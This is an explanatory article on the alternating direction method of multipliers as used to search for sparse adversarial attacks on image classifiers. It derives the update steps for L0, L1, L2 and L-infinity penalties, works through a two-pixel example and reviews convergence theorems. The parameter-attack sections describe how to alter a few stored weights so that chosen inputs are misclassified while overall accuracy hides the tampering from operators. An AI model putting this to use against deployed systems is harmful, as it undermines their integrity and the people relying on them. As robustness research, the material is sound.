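# The alternating direction method of multipliers for sparse attacks on trained models

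## Attacks that count changes, and why gradient descent cannot minimise a count

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is an optimisation method from the 1970s that breaks a difficult problem into easier parts and solves them in turn. Since 2018 researchers have used it to search for sparse attacks on neural networks. A sparse attack makes a trained model give a wrong answer by changing as few image pixels, model parameters or bits in memory as possible. Researchers mostly use these attacks to diagnose weaknesses. If changing three pixels is enough to change the label a model gives an image, the model is fragile in a way that its accuracy on ordinary images does not show.

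The models attacked here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, usually an image stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final softmax layer turns the logits $Z(x)$ into probabilities, and the model outputs the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label $t$ chosen in advance, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. It treats the untargeted attack as the weaker of the two, since an attacker can run a targeted attack on every wrong label and keep the result that changes the input least.

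Most of this work assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, because an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, and the bound is likely to be tighter when the attacker knows more. If an attack succeeds by changing five pixels, then five are enough, but failing to find an attack with a weak search proves very little.

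### Changing one input, or changing the model

An attacker who changes a model's parameters $\theta$ (its weights and biases) to $\theta + \delta$ affects every input the model receives, while one who changes an input $x$ to $x + \delta$ affects only that input. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why parameter attacks are harder. The other is that a network usually has far more parameters than an image has pixels.

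The global effect also changes what counts as success. Zhao and colleagues take $R$ images and require the modified model to give chosen wrong labels to the first $S$ and keep the correct labels on the remaining $R - S$. Without the second requirement, the attack could ruin the model's general accuracy, and the model's operators would soon notice. Their attacker also knows where the parameters are stored in memory, but does not know the training or test data.

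### Four ways to measure a change

Papers on these attacks measure the change $\delta$ with one of four norms. The table works them out for two short vectors.

| Norm | What it measures | (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of absolute values | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.25 |

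The two vectors have the same L2 length, although the first changes only half the entries and the second changes all of them. The second is even the smaller change under L-infinity. L0 is strictly a count, not a norm, because doubling a vector doubles any true norm but doesn't change the number of nonzero entries.

Each pixel in a colour image has three values (red, green and blue). Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of the three differs, while *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024), a more recent sparse attack, counts every changed value separately. The same altered image can therefore have a count three times as high in one paper as in another, so anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention each paper uses.

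The reasons for counting changes differ between inputs and parameters. For inputs, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an L0 attack as a test of how vulnerable a model is to failed pixels, or to large changes confined to a small part of an object. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, give the example of a few raindrops that catch the sun on a stop sign. Cinà and colleagues add that a sparse attack identifies the features a decision depends on most, and that it can expose weaknesses that L2 and L-infinity tests miss. For parameters, an attacker needs effort to find and alter each location in physical memory, so the number of locations is a fair proxy for the difficulty of the attack, and the size of each change matters less.

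### Why the count gives descent nothing to follow

Gradient descent computes how the objective would respond to a slight change in each entry, then moves every entry a little in the direction that helps. The number of nonzero entries in (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4) is 2, and this count stays at 2 if the second entry shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, or even to 0.01. The slope is zero throughout, and the count falls to 1 only when the entry reaches zero. Moving the first entry from 0 to 0.0001 raises the count to 3, just as moving it to 0.9 would. The count jumps when an entry leaves zero, so it has no derivative at zero.

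If we add the count to a loss that measures whether the attack works, the sum has the same gradient as the loss alone wherever the entries of $\delta$ are non-zero. The count therefore has no effect on gradient descent, which can spread small changes over the entire image. By contrast, the squared L2 norm has slope $2\delta_i$ in each entry, so it always pulls entries towards zero and pulls harder on larger ones.

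Gradient descent cannot minimise the count of changes because the count is flat everywhere except where a change is zero. Carlini and Wagner, and Zhao and colleagues in the parameter attack, attribute the problem to the count being non-differentiable, which is a little imprecise. The L1 norm has no derivative at zero either, but people minimise it routinely because it has a steady slope on either side of zero that leads back to it.

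Exact minimisation of a count is NP-hard, so a cleverer algorithm than gradient descent would not necessarily solve the problem either. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even linear problems are NP-hard in this way. According to *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (2015), Natarajan proved in 1995 that it is NP-hard to find the $x$ with the fewest non-zero entries such that $Ax$ lies within a given distance of $b$.

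*A Risk Ratio Comparison of l_0 and l_1 Penalized Regression* (2015) summarises the proof. Let $b$ be a vector of ones and let every column of $A$ contain exactly three ones. With a tight tolerance, every row needs at least one chosen column. Each column covers three rows, so the answer needs at least a third as many columns as there are rows, and it can reach that minimum only if some set of columns covers every row without overlap. Deciding whether such a set exists is a classic combinatorial problem called exact cover by 3-sets. Finding an approximate answer is also hard in general. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) proves this for sparse regression, even when the algorithm is allowed to relax both the sparsity and the accuracy of its answer.

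*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives a more direct result for neural networks. It studies the problem of deciding whether flipping at most $k$ yes-or-no features can change a classifier's output. This is easy for a linear classifier, since one can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current decision, flip the top $k$ and check the output. For networks with ReLU units (the common kind, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero), the problem is NP-complete, even with only a few layers. Ranking the features no longer works because the effect of one flip can depend on which other features are flipped.

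Trying every combination is impractical. A CIFAR-10 image is a colour photograph only 32 pixels square, but it has 3,072 values, and there are more than two quadrillion ways to choose five of them, not counting the choice of new values.

These are worst-case theorems, though. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by building networks that encode a graph problem, which doesn't imply that the problem is equally hard for a network trained on photographs. *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues, 2021), a survey of optimisation problems that involve counts, argues that exact solvers often do well on large practical instances, provided they exploit the structure of the particular problem. NP-hardness does rule out, on standard assumptions, a fast general method that always returns the true minimum. Carlini and Wagner say that their own L0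 attack finds a "minimal (but possibly not minimum)" set of pixels, meaning that the attack can't find any more pixels to drop from the set, but a quite different and smaller set may exist. The counts in the experimental literature may also be above the true minimum, unless the researchers supply a proof of optimality.

### The objective, and the margin loss

Stated exactly, the attacker's problem is to minimise some measure $D(\delta)$ of the change, subject to the model giving label $t$. An attack on an image also has to keep every pixel of $x + \delta$ between 0 and 1. The usual next step is to fold the label requirement into the objective:

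$$\min_{\delta}\; D(\delta) + g(\delta).$$

The most literal choice of $g$ is zero when the model gives label $t$ and infinity otherwise. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) begins with this version and then abandons it because it has the same defect as the count. It is flat on each side of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary, so a change that gets nine tenths of the way there scores no better than no change.

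Its replacement is the margin loss, which they adapt from Carlini and Wagner:

$$g(\delta) = c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_j - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The loss is the highest score among the rival classes minus the target's score, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. The weight $c$ sets how much the label matters relative to the size of the change. Suppose $c$ is 1, $\kappa$ is 0, three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1, and the attacker wants the second. The loss is 2. A change that moves the logits to 4.2, 3.9 and 1 lowers the loss to 0.3, so descent can make progress before the label changes. At 4.0, 4.1 and 1 the model gives the target label and the loss is zero. From there on the loss is flat, and only the size of the change is left to reduce. With $\kappa = 1$, descent would keep increasing the target's lead until it reached a full point, which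 would make the model more confident in the wrong label but require a larger change.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found that the worst led to changes about three times as large as the best. The margin on the logits worked best. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the one that earlier work had mostly recommended, worked worst. Their explanation is that losses built on the softmax probabilities have almost no slope near the original image and a steep one near the boundary (on average about $2^{-20}$ against $2^{-1}$ for one such loss), so no single value of $c$ works well throughout the search.

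The parameter attack adds up one margin loss per image, each with its own weight. In each loss, $t$ is the chosen wrong label if the image is one of the $S$ under attack and the correct label otherwise, so the same formula forces errors on the attacked images and keeps the rest correctly classified.

### A price per change, or a limit on changes

The count itself can enter the problem as a penalty or as a hard limit. A penalty adds a fixed weight to the objective for every non-zero entry, and the optimisation determines how many there are. A hard limit allows at most $k$ non-zero entries, and the optimisation finds the best result among those solutions. With many familiar penalties, including L1, every limit has a penalty weight that gives the same answer, but with a count some limits have no such weight.

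Tillmann and colleagues show this with a regression problem in two unknowns. The lowest achievable error is 1 with no non-zero entries, 0.8 with one and 0 with two. Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ for each non-zero entry makes the totals $1$, $0.8 + \lambda$ and $2\lambda$. One entry beats none only if $\lambda$ is below 0.2, and beats two only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. No $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the one-entry solution never minimises the total, although it is optimal when at most one non-zero entry is allowed. However, any solution that does minimise the total is also optimal under a limit equal to its number of non-zero entries.

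In principle, the gap is not very worrying for an attack on one image. The attacker needs the margin loss to reach zero, and a large enough weight on that loss makes a failed attack score worse than a successful one, even if the failed one makes fewer changes. The gap matters more for an attack on the parameters. An attacker who wants ten errors might accept seven for a third of the changes, and a penalty can miss that compromise whatever its weight.

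A minimum-norm attack looks for the fewest changed values that succeed on each image, so one run gives the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) at every value of $k$. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget. When Cinà and colleagues compared the two types, they ran the fixed-budget attacks at 24, 50 and 100 changed values on the smaller images.

### The usual ways round

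The most common substitute for the count is the L1 norm, which is convex. Minimising it tends to give sparse solutions, though it can give a less sparse solution whose entries are smaller. Greedy methods either add the pixel (or pair of pixels) that most helps the target class at each step or, as in Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, start from all the pixels and repeatedly freeze those that matter least. Smoothing replaces the count with a function that has a useful gradient. Cinà and colleagues use $\delta_i^2/(\delta_i^2 + \sigma)$ with a small $\sigma$, but this alone still leaves every input value slightly altered, so they also set small entries to zero at each step. Splitting, which ADMM uses, keeps the exact count but applies it to one copy of the change and the network's loss to another, with a further term that pulls the two copies together.

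## The derivation: how ADMM splits the objective, and what changes between L0 and L2

ADMM is much older than the attacks that use it. *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (Boyd, Parikh and colleagues, 2011) traces it to work by Glowinski and Marrocco and by Gabay and Mercier in the mid-1970s, with similar ideas going back to the 1950s. Most of the theory was in place by the mid-1990s, but the method became popular in statistics and machine learning only after the 2011 review. The review recommends it mainly for problems so large that many computers must share the work. Attack researchers instead adopted it because it can handle a term with no useful gradient separately from the rest of the objective.

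### Two copies of one change

The attacker wants to minimise $D(\delta) + g(\delta)$, where $D$ measures the change and $g$ is the weighted margin loss. Either term is manageable alone. The smallest possible count is zero, for no change at all, and ordinary gradient descent can reduce the margin loss. The trouble comes from having both terms act on the same variable, so ADMM duplicates the variable and gives each term its own copy:

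$$\min_{\delta,\,z}\; D(\delta) + g(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta = z.$$

Here $\delta$ is the sparse copy and $z$ is the model copy, which passes through the network as $x + z$. This problem has the same solutions as the original, but the link between the two terms is now an explicit constraint, which the method can loosen at first and tighten as it goes.

The tool for this is the augmented Lagrangian:

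$$L_\rho(\delta, z, u) = D(\delta) + g(z) + u^{T}(\delta - z) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \delta - z\rVert_2^2.$$

The last term penalizes differences between the copies, with a weight set by the penalty parameter $\rho$. If it were the only link, the copies would usually settle at different values, because $D$ and $g$ pull them apart and the penalty pulls them together only when they differ. A very large $\rho$ would shrink the gap, but it would also prevent either copy from moving far in one step. The term $u^T(\delta - z)$ solves this. The vector $u$ holds one Lagrange multiplier per entry, and each multiplier adds a constant pull, even when the copies are equal. The algorithm adjusts the multipliers until the copies match.

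Hestenes and Powell proposed this combination in the late 1960s as the "method of multipliers", which minimises over both variables at once. Minimising jointly would put the count and the network back into a single problem. ADMM minimises over one variable and then the other, which is why it is called "alternating direction".

The formulas become shorter with the scaled dual variable $s = u/\rho$. Writing $r = \delta - z$ and completing the square gives

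$$u^{T}r + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert r\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert r + s\rVert_2^2 - \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert s\rVert_2^2.$$

The final term contains neither $\delta$ nor $z$, so it has no effect on either minimisation. Each round of ADMM then consists of three updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta^{k+1} &= \arg\min_{\delta}\; D(\delta) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert \delta - z^{k} + s^{k}\rVert_2^2,\\
z^{k+1} &= \arg\min_{z}\; g(z) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert \delta^{k+1} - z + s^{k}\rVert_2^2,\\
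s^{k+1} &= s^{k} + \delta^{k+1} - z^{k+1}.
\end{aligned}$$

If $s$ starts at zero, the third line makes it the running sum of the differences $\delta - z$. If an entry of $\delta$ stays above the matching entry of $z$ for several rounds, the matching entry of $s$ grows, which lowers the target $z - s$ for the next sparse copy and raises the target $\delta + s$ for the next model copy. The targets keep shifting this way until the two values meet.

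The third line also has a less obvious consequence. If $g$ is smooth near the new $z$ and the second update is exact, the derivative of the second objective is zero there, so $\nabla g(z^{k+1}) = \rho(\delta^{k+1} - z^{k+1} + s^k) = \rho s^{k+1}$. The scaled dual variable is therefore the gradient of the loss divided by $\rho$, and the next target for the sparse copy is

$$z - s = z - \frac{1}{\rho}\nabla g(z).$$

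This is a gradient descent step on the loss with step size $1/\rho$. So the sparse copy receives information from the network about which entries matter, even though its update doesn't include the network.

The algorithms in the attack papers stop when both $\lVert \delta^{k+1} - z^{k+1}\rVert_2^2$ and $\lVert z^{k+1} - z^{k}\rVert_2^2$ fall below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The first test checks that the copies agree. The second is needed because the algorithm computes $\delta^{k+1}$ from the old $z$, so $\delta^{k+1}$ is out of date if $z$ is still moving. Boyd and colleagues use nearly the same pair of tests, but they multiply the movement in $z$ by $\rho$. In their input experiments, Zhao and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance: 10 for L0 and L2, 80 for L1 and 100 for L-infinity.

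The notation differs between papers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues use $\delta$ and $z$ as here in *Reinforced Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using ADMM*. The universal framework duplicates the altered image instead of the change, so its formulas contain an extra $x_0$ for the original image. In the parameter attack, Zhao and colleagues swap the two letters, so that $z$ is the sparse copy and $\delta$ goes through the network.

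### Updating the sparse copy

With $a = z - s$, the first update is

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(\delta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \delta - a\rVert_2^2.$$

This is a proximal step, which *Proximal Algorithms* (Parikh and Boyd, 2013) describes as a compromise between minimising a function and staying near a given point. Their theory assumes a convex function. The L0 count is not convex, but its proximal step still has a simple exact solution.

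Both the count and the squared distance are sums over entries, so we can solve for each entry separately. Take one entry $a_i$. Setting $\delta_i$ to zero costs $\frac{\rho}{2}a_i^2$. Any non-zero value costs 1 for the count plus $\frac{\rho}{2}(\delta_i - a_i)^2$ for the distance, and the cheapest choice is $\delta_i = a_i$, which costs exactly 1. Keeping the entry is cheaper when $\frac{\rho}{2}a_i^2 > 1$, so

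$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i^2 > 2/\rho,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This rule is called hard thresholding. The proof in the universal framework is longer and compares the thresholded vector with alternatives that have more or fewer zeros. If $a_i^2$ equals $2/\rho$ exactly, keeping the entry and setting it to zero both add 1 to the objective. The input attacks therefore correctly keep such an entry, and the parameter attack correctly sets it to zero.

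Suppose $a = (0.90, -0.40, 0.25, 0.05)$ and $\rho = 20$. We keep an entry if its square exceeds 0.1, which means its magnitude exceeds about 0.316, so the result is $(0.90, -0.40, 0, 0)$. To check this, we can compare the objective for each number of kept entries. The two kept entries contribute 2, and the two set to zero add $10 \times (0.25^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.65$, for a total of 2.65. The total would be 3.25 if we kept only the first entry, 3.025 if we kept the first three, 4 if we kept all four, and 10.35 if we kept none.

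The general problem is NP-hard because changes interact in the network. This step doesn't involve the network, so simple arithmetic can minimise the count exactly. ADMM moves all the interaction between entries into the model copy's update, which it solves only approximately.

The squared L2 norm needs a different formula. Setting the derivative of $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\delta - a\rVert_2^2$ to zero gives $2\delta + \rho(\delta - a) = 0$, and so

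$$\delta = \frac{\rho}{2+\rho}\,a.$$

With squared L2, every entry is multiplied by the same factor, here $20/22$, so none becomes zero unless it was already zero. L0 instead sets small entries to zero and leaves large ones unchanged.

The two input attacks penalise the squared length, but the parameter attack penalises the length itself, and this changes the formula. Among all vectors $\delta$ of a given length, the closest to $a$ points in the same direction as $a$, so only the length $\ell$ remains to be chosen. Minimising $\ell + \frac{\rho}{2}(\ell - \lVert a\rVert_2)^2$ gives $\ell = \lVert a\rVert_2 - 1/\rho$, or zero if that is negative. In full,

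$$\delta = \begin{cases}\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{\rho\lVert a\rVert_2}\right)a & \text{if } \lVert a\rVert_2 \ge 1/\rho,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The whole vector either gets shorter by a fixed amount or becomes zero. This can't set individual entries to zero separately, so it doesn't produce a sparse attack either.

L1 falls between L0 and the L2 penalties. For a positive entry, the derivative condition is $1 + \rho(\delta_i - a_i) = 0$, so $\delta_i = a_i - 1/\rho$. For a negative entry, $\delta_i = a_i + 1/\rho$. The update therefore subtracts $1/\rho$ from each magnitude and stops at zero, a rule called soft thresholding. It produces exact zeros, as L0 does, but also shrinks the entries that remain. With $\rho = 20$, it zeroes only entries with magnitudes up to 0.05, compared with 0.316 for L0.

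For L-infinity, a short calculation gives the step exactly. Parikh and Boyd show that the proximal step of any norm equals $a$ minus the nearest point to $a$ in a ball of the "dual" norm, and the dual of L-infinity is L1. Here this means lowering the largest magnitudes to a common ceiling until the total reduction is $1/\rho$. In the example only the first entry changes, from 0.90 to 0.85. Zhao and colleagues state that the step has no closed-form solution and solve it numerically with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each entry. They consider the extra computation negligible beside that of the network.

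A hard limit on the number of changes is just as easy to handle as a penalty on each change. If at most $k$ entries may be non-zero, the permitted vector nearest to $a$ keeps the $k$ entries of $a$ with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero, as Boyd and colleagues note. The cut-off then depends on how the magnitudes rank, not on $\rho$.

| Penalty or limit on δ | What the update does to a | Result for ρ = 20 |
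|---|---|---|
| L0 | erases entries whose square is below 2/ρ | (0.90, −0.40, 0, 0) |
| At most two non-zero entries | keeps the two largest magnitudes | (0.90, −0.40, 0, 0) |
| L1 | moves each entry towards zero by 1/ρ | (0.85, −0.35, 0.20, 0) |
| L2, squared | multiplies every entry by ρ/(2+ρ) | (0.818, −0.364, 0.227, 0.045) |
| L2, unsquared | shortens the whole vector by 1/ρ | (0.856, −0.380, 0.238, 0.048) |
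| L-infinity | lowers the largest magnitudes | (0.85, −0.40, 0.25, 0.05) |

### Updating the model copy

The second update is the same for every norm, because $D$ doesn't appear in it:

$$\min_{z}\; g(z) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert z - (\delta + s)\rVert_2^2.$$

The goal of this step is to find a change that makes the network give the target label while staying close to $\delta + s$. Because $g$ contains the whole network, the solution has no exact formula. But every term now has a usable gradient, and the attack papers offer two ways to proceed.

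In the L0 and L2 experiments, each run of Adam in the input attacks takes 1,000 steps. Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

They also have to keep the pixels of $x + z$ between 0 and 1, which they do by a change of variable:

$$x + z = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big).$$

Tanh maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side is always a valid pixel value and Adam can vary $w$ freely. When $w$ is 0 the pixel is mid-grey at 0.5, and when $w$ is 2 it is about 0.98. Exactly 0 or 1 would require an infinite $w$. However, the slope of the pixel value with respect to $w$ is 0.5 at mid-grey but only about 0.035 at $w = 2$, so the same gradient on the pixel gives a much smaller gradient on $w$ when the pixel is nearly white or nearly black.

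The substitution restricts only the model copy, $z$. Until the copies agree, $x + \delta$ can have pixels outside the valid range and may not fool the network, while $x + z$ is a valid image but may contain many tiny changes. An attack that stops after ten rounds therefore has to check the image it reports for these problems.

The parameter attack avoids the inner loop with a linearised step. Zhao and colleagues replace each image's loss $g_i$ by its first-order approximation around the current model copy $z^k$, and add a term $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert z - z^k\rVert_2^2$ to discourage moves so large that the approximation fails. Let $G$ be the sum of the losses over all $R$ images. The problem becomes

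$$\min_{z}\; \nabla G(z^k)^{T}(z - z^k) + \frac{\alpha R}{2}\lVert z - z^k\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \delta^{k+1} - z + s^k\rVert_2^2.$$

Everything in it is linear or quadratic in $z$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\nabla G(z^k) + \alpha R\,(z - z^k) + \rho\,(z - \delta^{k+1} - s^k) = 0,$$

and collecting the terms in $z$ gives the update:

$$z^{k+1} = \frac{\rho\,(\delta^{k+1} + s^k) + \alpha R\, z^k - \nabla G(z^k)}{\alpha R + \rho}.$$

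The new model copy is a weighted average of its target $\delta^{k+1} + s^k$ and its old position $z^k$, shifted in the direction that lowers the loss. With a little rearrangement the same formula reads

$$z^{k+1} = z^k - \frac{1}{\alpha R + \rho}\Big(\nabla G(z^k) + \rho\,(z^k - \delta^{k+1} - s^k)\Big),$$

which is one step of gradient descent on the original, unapproximated objective, with step size $1/(\alpha R + \rho)$. Suppose a single parameter has $z^k = 0.2$, target 0.5 and loss gradient −3, with $\rho = 2$ and $\alpha R = 8$. Both versions give 0.56. The step is past the target because the loss pushes in the same direction.

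Zhao and colleagues present this as an analytical solution, but it is one only for the approximate problem. On the original problem, the parameter attack takes one gradient step per round, while the input attacks take a thousand. Each round therefore needs much less computation, but the model copy may still be far from the minimum when the round ends.

An image that already has the required label by a clear margin adds nothing to the gradient, because its loss is flat, but it still adds $\alpha$ to the formula's denominator. When $R$ is large and most images already have their required labels, as when an attacker wants to keep a thousand labels unchanged, the steps become very short unless $\alpha$ is small.

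### A complete run on two pixels

A linear classifier for two-pixel images is enough to show how the three updates work together. Suppose the best rival class leads the target by 1 on the original image, and a change $z = (z_1, z_2)$ reduces this lead to $1 - 2z_1 - z_2$. The attack succeeds once the lead is zero. Changing only the first pixel by 0.5 achieves this, so the minimum L0 count is one pixel. The successful change with the smallest L2 norm is $(0.4, 0.2)$, which alters both pixels.

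With $c = 20$, $\kappa = 0$ and $\rho = 20$, the model copy's update is exact if both pixels have room to move. It leaves $\delta + s$ where it is if that point already succeeds, and otherwise moves it to the nearest point on the boundary. Starting from zero, the L0 version runs as follows.

| Round | a = z − s, from the round before | Sparse copy δ | Model copy z | Dual s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
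| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | (−0.4, −0.2) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0) | (0.48, 0.04) | (−0.08, −0.04) |
| 4 | (0.56, 0.08) | (0.56, 0) | (0.512, −0.024) | (−0.032, −0.016) |
| 5 | (0.544, −0.008) | (0.544, 0) | (0.512, −0.016) | (0, 0) |
| 6 | (0.512, −0.016) | (0.512, 0) | (0.512, 0) | (0, 0) |

In round 3 the threshold sets the change to the second pixel to zero, and the sparse copy alone no longer fools the classifier. The model copy then restores a little of that change. Over the next rounds the change to the first pixel grows until it is enough on its own, and from round 6 nothing changes. The result alters one pixel, the smallest possible number, by 0.512, although 0.5 would be enough. The L0 penalty does not reduce the excess because it is the same for any nonzero change to a pixel.

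If we replace hard thresholding with multiplication by $20/22$ and keep the other two lines, the loop converges to $(0.4, 0.2)$, the shortest successful change. This version also shows why the dual variable $s$ is necessary. If $s$ stays at zero, the model copy still converges to $(0.4, 0.2)$, but the sparse copy converges to about $(0.364, 0.182)$, where the rival class still leads by 0.09.

### What has to change besides the formula

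*Reinforced Adversarial Attacks* claims that its framework covers L2 and L0 "with minor changes", and the parameter-attack paper makes a similar claim. This is accurate for the loop itself, because only the first of the three updates depends on the norm, and switching from L2 to L0 replaces one line of arithmetic. Tuning changes more, because the constants $c$ and $\rho$ have different roles under the two norms.

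In the L0 attack, with the loss weight $c$ set to 20, reducing the rival's lead by one point offsets twenty changed values in the objective. A separate weight on the count would add nothing, since multiplying the count by a number has the same effect as dividing both $c$ and $\rho$ by that number. The constant $\rho$ keeps the copies close to each other, but for L0 it also sets the cut-off, so no non-zero entry of the sparse copy can be smaller in magnitude than $\sqrt{2/\rho}$.

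In the L2 attack, Zhao and colleagues fix $\rho$ at 20 and search for $c$. In each of the ten rounds, they try nine values of $c$, starting from 0.001, to find the smallest that brings the margin loss to zero. With 1,000 Adam steps for each value, this comes to 90,000 gradient computations per attack. They report that changing $\rho$ then makes little difference to the results. The search probably explains this. With the smallest $c$ that succeeds, the model copy moves roughly to the successful point nearest $\delta + s$, and changing the weight $\rho$ on distance doesn't change which point is nearest.

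The L0 attack does the reverse, fixing $c$ and searching over nine values of $\rho$. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, $c$ is 20 and the search starts at $\rho = 3$. On CIFAR-10, $c$ is 200 and the search starts at $\rho = 40$. These starting values give minimum changes of about 0.82 and 0.22, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Below $\rho = 2$ the minimum would exceed 1, which is more than any pixel can change, so the copies could agree only on making no change.

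Zhao and colleagues find that a larger $\rho$ raises the attack success rate but also the number of changes. The two-pixel example does the same. With $\rho = 100$ the cut-off is 0.14, and the L0 loop settles on $(0.4, 0.2)$, which succeeds but changes two pixels although one would be enough. With $\rho = 20$ it finds the one-pixel attack. With $\rho = 5$ the cut-off is 0.63 and the loop repeats the same three rounds indefinitely, even though a one-pixel change of 0.7 would satisfy every condition.

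Changing $c$ changes the problem being solved, because $c$ sets the trade-off in the attacker's objective between getting the desired label and keeping the change small. The parameter $\rho$ appears only in the algorithm, so a search over $\rho$ with $c$ fixed reruns the algorithm on the same problem. In the L0 attack, those runs can reach different solutions.

Boyd and colleagues describe a standard remedy for slow progress, which doubles $\rho$ when the copies are too far apart compared with how much $z$ is still moving, halves it in the opposite case, and rescales $s$ to match. In an L0 attack, each adjustment would also move the cut-off and could erase or restore pixels in the middle of a run.

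With a hard limit of $k$ non-zero entries, $k$ would control the sparsity and $\rho$ would only penalize differences between the copies. In a regression example, Boyd and colleagues found it much easier to set the number of non-zero entries directly than to tune an L1 penalty until it gave the desired number. But an attacker looking for the fewest possible changes doesn't know that number in advance and would have to search over $k$ instead.

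## Convergence: what has been proved and what the attack papers assume

In the two-pixel example, ADMM converged to a one-pixel attack when $\rho$ was 20 but cycled when $\rho$ was 5. Whether the method converges, how quickly, and to what kind of solution depend on the two functions it splits. Mathematicians have largely answered these questions for convex functions. The attacks combine a count with a neural network's loss, neither of which is convex, and the theorems for such problems guarantee much less.

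### Convex problems

A function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. The count of non-zero entries is not convex, because $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have one non-zero entry each and their midpoint has two. The margin loss of a network with hidden layers is generally not convex either.

When both functions are convex, two-copy ADMM converges for every positive $\rho$, under mild technical conditions. The copies come to agree and the objective approaches its minimum, so a poor choice of $\rho$ only slows convergence. The error in the objective after $r$ rounds is only guaranteed to be of order $1/r$, so ten times the accuracy can take ten times as many rounds.

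Linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, is much faster. A factor of two reduces the error about a thousandfold in ten rounds. Most earlier proofs of linear convergence required strong convexity, which means that a function curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. Hong and Luo (2012), in *On the Linear Convergence of the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, replaced this requirement with an error bound, under which the distance to the solution is at most a constant times the amount by which the current point violates the optimality conditions. An algorithm that has nearly stopped moving must then be close to a solution. *The exact worst-case convergence rate of the alternating direction method of multipliers* (2022) lists error bounds and smoothness as the two usual assumptions behind linear rates, so even convex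 problems need an additional assumption.

Hong and Luo allow each function to have a smooth, strictly convex part, plus a part that is piecewise linear or a combination of L1 and L2 norms. The variables must lie in a bounded region with flat sides. Standard ADMM adds the disagreement $\delta - z$ to $s$ in every round, but Hong and Luo first multiply it by a separate step size, which their theorem requires to be "sufficiently small". The standard update may not meet that condition.

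Some attacks meet the theorem's other conditions. For a linear classifier, the margin loss is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear. The valid pixel range is a bounded box. An L1, L2 or L-infinity attack on that classifier would therefore converge linearly with a small enough dual step. The theorem no longer applies if the penalty is L0 or the model has a hidden layer of ReLU units.

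### A theorem that allows the count

*Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (Wang, Yin and Zeng, 2015) contains the most relevant non-convex result. Its theorem allows the first function to be almost any lower semicontinuous function, meaning one whose value at a point is never higher than the values it approaches nearby. The count of nonzero entries qualifies because it can drop when an entry reaches zero but can't rise there, so the theorem covers the exact L0 penalty without smoothing.

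The demanding condition applies to the function whose variable is updated last, which in the attacks is the network's loss $g$. There must be a constant $L$ such that moving $z$ by any distance $d$ changes the gradient of $g$ by at most $Ld$. The penalty parameter $\rho$ must also be large enough compared with $L$.

The reason for both conditions is the link between the dual variable and the loss. After an exact update of the model copy, $s$ equals $\nabla g(z)/\rho$, so

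$$\lVert s^{k+1} - s^k\rVert_2 \le \frac{L}{\rho}\,\lVert z^{k+1} - z^k\rVert_2.$$

Wang and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian to measure progress. The sparse copy's update can't raise it. The model copy's update lowers it by at least $\frac{\rho - L}{2}\lVert z^{k+1}-z^k\rVert_2^2$, and the dual update raises it by $\rho\lVert s^{k+1}-s^k\rVert_2^2$, which is at most $\frac{L^2}{\rho}\lVert z^{k+1}-z^k\rVert_2^2$. The decrease is larger than the increase when $\rho > 2L$. Because the augmented Lagrangian is also bounded below, it converges, and the changes between iterations shrink to zero. Their own proof uses a little stricter bound, which is $\rho > 4L + 2$ for two copies of one variable.

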